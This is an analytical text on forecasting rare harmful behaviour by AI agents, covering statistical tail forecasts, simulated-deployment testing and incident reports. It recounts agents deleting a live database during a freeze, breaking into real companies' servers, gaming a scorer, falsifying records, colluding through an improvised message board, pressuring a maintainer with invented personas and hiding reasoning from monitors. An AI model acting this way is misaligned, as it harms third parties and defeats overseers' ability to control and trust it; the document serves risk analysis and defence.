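An analyst also can't learn much from a chain about an action that never appears in the logs, because there is nothing to count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by measuring each input's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. A request might get a safe answer in all 50 tries and still have a *p* of 0.001. A thousand measurements of *p* contain much more information than a thousand records that the behaviour didn't occur.

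Most of the risk comes from the few inputs with the highest *p*, and a larger set of inputs is likely to contain worse ones. So the researchers forecast how the highest values grow with the number of inputs. They first convert each *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p* and has no upper limit, so an analyst can extend a line through the scores indefinitely without getting a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. If it takes the Gumbel shape, the score that one input in *n* exceeds rises linearly with ln *n*. Jones and colleagues assume this shape, fit the line to the ten highest scores in their test set, and extend it to larger values of *n*.

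For *p* itself, this means that every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by the same fraction. Suppose the build-repair team has estimated, for 1,000 different task descriptions, the chance that each one leads the agent to publish a library. The top 1 in 100 have a *p* of at least 0.0001, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 0.001. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a fall of a quarter, and the team can continue the pattern:

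| Inputs | −ln *p* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 0.02 |

A company that gives the agent 100,000 different tasks should expect the riskiest one to have about a 2% chance of causing a publication, which is 20 times the chance for the riskiest task in the test.

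The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the figure for the top 1 in 1,000 were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be about 6%. If it were 0.0005, the forecast would be about 0.6%. A fourfold difference in one measurement therefore changes the forecast tenfold. Using ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which inputs are in the test set.

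Measuring such small probabilities can also take a lot of computation. When the behaviour is one exact piece of text, a researcher can calculate *p* in a single pass from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words in that text. Most of the paper's experiments on harmful instructions use this method. It does not work for a publication that comes at the end of a long run, because the outcome also depends on the environment's replies. The team would have to repeat each task many times and count the publications, and finding a *p* of 0.0001 this way takes tens of thousands of repeats.

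### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 requests, fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a sample of 100 to 1,000, and forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the sample.

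| | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method is therefore usually fairly good but occasionally useless, and the analyst can't tell from a forecast which kind it is. More data improves accuracy, and when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line's other advantage is that it more often errs by forecasting too high, which is safer because a forecast that is too low can persuade a developer to release a model it should have held back.

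The researchers also applied the method to harmful choices, which are closer to an agent's out-of-scope actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) for assistants with different jobs and personalities. Each assistant answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. Here *p* is the probability that the model picks the harmful option.

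The line's forecasts of the highest *p* were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. In the more useful cases, where no prompt in the test set had pushed *p* above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The line was much better at forecasting how many prompts would push *p* above 0.5, with an average error of about one power of ten, compared with about four for the bell curve. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods forecast the highest value about equally well. The researchers also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

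Later work has developed the idea in two directions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) looks for more efficient ways to estimate each input's risk, then uses extreme value theory to calculate the chance that at least one of *n* new inputs will exceed a chosen level. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the Gumbel line as the forecasting method and fine-tunes the model so that the line accurately predicts the model's worst results. This is appealing for risk analysis, although making failures more predictable doesn't necessarily reduce them.

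### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Each of these fits describes a single model, and when a developer replaces that model, the records describe a system no longer in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead test the new model on conversations recorded with the current one. They take a random sample of recent conversations, with personal details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grading model labels it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show a given kind is the forecast of how common it will be after release. The researchers can later check the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

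The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the software after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 out of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. That is far more precise than the event tree's range of 100. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so any forecast that ranked them roughly correctly would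 correlate well.

A harder standard to beat is the assumption that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less, because the simulation adds errors of its own. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

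The researchers also tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests use conversations chosen because they had caused problems before.

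The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation's set-up. They found that the set-up caused most of the large errors. They estimate that the worst remaining error with a perfect set-up would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected the likely main cause, a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users.

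Replaying real conversations also largely avoids agents recognising that they are being tested. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.2 was asked to tell evaluations from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It labelled nearly 100% of the older kinds of test as evaluations.

Outside auditors don't have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. About 64% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than guessing but not a strong basis for a decision.

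### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot, because its next step depends on what its last command did. If the new build-repair agent runs a command the old one never tried, the log contains no result for it. Running the command on the real registry could cause the harm the team wants to forecast.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying an old investigation with a new model, giving it the same tool results the old model received. The software then compares the two models' observations, inferences and final verdicts. The method suits an agent that diagnoses database faults, because the evidence is the same whoever reads it. It is much less informative about an agent that would have run different commands.

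Williams and colleagues use another language model to simulate the replies. They give it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past commands with their real results, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. A separate language model acted as judge and had to pick the real ending from a pair, one real and one simulated. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When it had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

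The simulator is probably weakest when the new model takes a substantially different path from the original run, which is also when a threat modeller needs it most. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less helpful in such cases. If the old agent never published a library and the new one tries to, the simulator has to make up how the registry, the second agent and the forty projects would respond. It can still record the attempt, which is the main thing the team wants to know about.

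OpenAI now uses these forecasts in its release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the simulated rate of "severity-3" actions, which a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval or switching off a monitoring system. This category is close to what "out of scope" means here. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models the card covers, would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its own staff used Sol.

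This is encouraging because the forecast was about unrequested actions by real agents and turned out roughly right. However, it is a single comparison, made by the developer on its own staff's work, and some of the replayed situations came from an early version of Sol. OpenAI had also published forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour in ChatGPT, but then changed its simulation software so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates.

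OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, Astra had a higher rate of out-of-scope attacks than Sol. Both results can be right, because ordinary coding work offers few opportunities to attack anyone. An analyst estimating a rate for her own agent has to decide which of these two situations is closer to the agent's own.

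The fall in flags may also partly reflect what the monitor could detect. OpenAI judged Sol's misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. The Astra card reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the monitor relied on the reasoning again, it could have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI has since added to the card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

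### What the records leave out

Like the threat catalogues, these methods require somebody to specify the behaviour first. The analyst defines the unsafe state in *ProbGuard*, chooses what to test each output for in the work of Jones and colleagues, and writes the grading model's instructions in a simulated deployment.

Simulated deployment goes somewhat beyond this, because its software also searches the new model's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that this search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A similar search through replays of the build-repair agent could find the publication of the repaired library if the replays included a date-format fault and the searching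 model identified the publication as unauthorised.

These predictions are also reliable only if future conditions resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues drew their test inputs and later inputs from the same source, and tested no more than a thousandfold increase in the number of inputs. In practice, people change how they use a model once they learn what it can do. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. Giving an agent new access is a bigger change. If the team gives the build-repair agent its registry credential next month, no run recorded before then can show what the agent will do with it.

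A chain or line fitted to an old model's behaviour becomes unreliable when a new model replaces it, however much data went into the fit. Simulated deployment avoids part of this problem because the new model writes the replies, but the situations still come mostly from the old one. The researchers replaced only the last turn of each conversation, and early trials with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. An agent's choices accumulate over many more steps. If a newer build-repair agent downloaded the shared library at step 3, every later step would take place in a situation the old agent never reached.

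Simulations also can't measure very rare actions. OpenAI doesn't expect its own to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A company with 10,000 build-repair runs a year has much less data, and could well replay every run without seeing an action that its agent takes about once a year.

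## Incident reports: what agents did that nobody had planned for

Some agents have taken harmful actions that nobody planned for, and their operators have published accounts. Unlike staged tests, these incidents involved real targets, and the accounts show what the designers had assumed. The largest cases, all from 2026, happened during tests of hacking ability in which the developers had switched off the usual filters on dangerous activity. An earlier case comes from ordinary business use.

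### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts at the time, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature restored it.

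Lemkin was relying on an instruction that nothing enforced. The agent had direct access to the live database, so it could delete the data even though it wasn't authorised to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the agent does.

The person modelling the build-repair agent would have foreseen this kind of accident, since careless deletion was on her original list, but she might not have expected it right after an explicit order to change nothing. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" doesn't help her much, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the real cause.

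### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes (sealed-off environments) and had no direct internet access. They could install software through a package server inside OpenAI's network. The designers assumed that the server would only supply packages and that each agent would work alone.

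ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't exploit 30% to 40% of the programs in the specified way, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what happened next. They work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI. From 8 July, agents noticed traces of one another's activity on the package server and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production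 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

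An analyst who knew the agents' goal and worked out the easiest way to achieve it would therefore have predicted a quick, quiet cheat. To predict the attack, she would also have needed to know about the agents' mistaken belief. Adversarial risk analysis requires a distribution over beliefs, but probably no analyst would have included this one.

OpenAI instead describes the motive as an attempt to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many had several reasons, but the main one was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check the classification carefully, and they think the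 two motives often overlapped. If they are right about the scorer, removing every published solution from the internet would probably not have prevented the attack.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Yet of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Someone who assumed that these agents generally broke rules, or that they generally respected them, would not have predicted that they would break into a company's servers but refuse to send that email.

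OpenAI had seen much of this before. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open the files its task required tried to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet this way, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' traffic knocked the server out on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

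Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes that the significance of the messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

### Three real companies in a simulated exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet, the company found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in all. In each run, the task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a flag. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the model had no internet access. The model did have access, because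 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

Three models were involved, and each behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name. Over four runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it kept going.
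- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

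Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and published the package. This resembles the build-repair agent's release of a repaired library, except that Mythos 5's task was to attack something. Both agents harmed people they hadn't considered, and Mythos 5 didn't know that the security company existed.

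The designers had asked for attacks but hadn't expected any on real companies. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is convincing for the research model, which stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but that doesn't explain the other two. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

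Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. The total includes runs in which the simulated target worked as intended and the model had no reason to look elsewhere. In at least five of the six runs that went wrong, the model had first failed to reach its target. The event tree should therefore use the rate among runs in which the model couldn't reach its target, but that rate can't be calculated because Anthropic doesn't say how many such runs there were.

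### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unusual data transfers from a test of cyber capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' task was to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Staff had not told them to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

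Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The attempt came within about two weeks after another group of agents rejected an email as social engineering.

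An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and reused the accounts it left behind.

In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs with all the necessary instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough. It hadn't anticipated that agents would use that access to target people.

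### What 10 runs in 122 can tell an analyst

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 10/122, this gives 4.5% to 14.4%.

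However, AISI tested seven models, and they didn't behave alike. It reports that 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Sol's two actions came from a single run. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must therefore have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
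| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The 8.2% is an average of very different rates, weighted by how many runs AISI happened to give each model. At the observed rates, about 26 of the 122 runs would have included unsanctioned actions if all had used Mythos 5, compared with three or four if all had used Sol. No model in the table has a rate of 8.2%, so the figure isn't a forecast for any of them.

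The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the intervals. All the runs involved one kind of task, with open internet access and the filters off, and some had the faulty prompt. An analyst can't apply the result to a coding agent in an office, and even the 6.3% that Sol scored in the Institute's simulated attack test came from a different task. The count of 19 actions is even less useful as a rate, because most of them came from one agent's sustained effort.

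### Was the pattern foreseeable?

On one reading, these cases surprised people only in their details. Each of the cases from 2026 combined a hard goal with wide access and little supervision, and researchers already knew what agents tend to do in those conditions. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, applies his existing term for such behavior, "genie behavior", to the AISI case. The term presumably refers to the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. AISI had recently reported that every leading model it tested for cheating had cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

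OpenAI's data also fit this reading, since its agents were more likely to use the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had worked on them longer. The attack can also be explained without any hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

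The other reading is that some of the behaviour was new. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. The agents divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming tasks and vetoing one another's plans. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work traceable to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results might help the rest. An analyst who modelled each agent as maximising its own score would have ruled out such behaviour.

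Even this had a partial precedent, because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes that the unofficial cooperation grew out of that training. The choice of target also seems less new. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file had searched Hugging Face with a login credential that somebody had accidentally exposed online. AISI has more reason to call its own case new, since it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

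By the end of May, OpenAI had evidence that agents could reach the internet through the package server. It could have justified closing that route without predicting a message board with 1,200 users. But the coordination between agents matters a great deal when estimating the size of the harm. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them showed that a way in worked. An event tree that treated the agents' runs as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of hundreds misbehaving on the same day.

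The pattern is also easier to recognise after an incident. Many coding agents have a hard goal, wide access and little supervision, and have never attacked anybody. An analyst has good reason to look more closely at an agent with this combination, but can't estimate the probability of harm without knowing how often the combination leads to it.

### Access beyond authority

A simpler explanation is that the agents had more access than their tasks justified, which Carlucci and colleagues made the first hazard in their analysis of a coding agent. Lemkin's agent could change a live database during a freeze. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that nobody had meant to give them. AISI deliberately provided a connection, but only for downloading tools, and agents could also use it to create accounts and send messages. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the harm or the attempt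 in all three cases.

At OpenAI, agents could write on the message board using only the permissions they needed to install packages. After that, they relied on previously unknown software flaws and on credentials that strangers had left exposed on the internet. A review of the agents' permissions would have found the shared server but not the flaws in it, and it couldn't have found the strangers' credentials.

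### Changes to the threat models

All three organisations now plan for an agent that tries to exceed its task. OpenAI advises companies to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and to expect agents to combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed separately. It is redesigning its research systems so that if any single machine or service is compromised, several independent barriers remain. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a problem within another 30 minutes.

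Anthropic had regarded a test environment that contained only fictional companies as low-risk because there was nothing in it to steal. It now considers a capable agent itself a substantial threat wherever it runs. AISI recommends limiting in advance what an agent could do, so that containment doesn't depend on the agent's restraint. Both positions in effect place the agent outside the trust boundary, as a traditional threat modeller could have done from the start.

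OpenAI also ran an evaluation, created after the incident, in which the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. A rate measured in a bare test environment could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 for the commercial product, and vice versa.

### What the reports leave out

A case report usually starts from something that went wrong, so it gives little idea of how often things go right. Anthropic and AISI state how many runs they reviewed. OpenAI says only that it launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues' records cover only those that used the message board. Nobody has published how many times Replit's agent, or any similar product, worked on a live database without damaging it.

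The reports also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure had led it to search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything. AISI's agents had been acting out of scope for about three days before the alert, and the Institute is now checking its older tests for similar behaviour. An increase in reported cases could therefore mean that agents are misbehaving more, that people are looking harder, or both.

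The developers also decide much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern, two things an analyst would most want to know. The researchers also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their findings. Anthropic withheld most of its records to protect the organisations affected. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

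Even the complete records might have misled the investigators. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer. The researchers also had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, because there were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The agents doing the reading made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.
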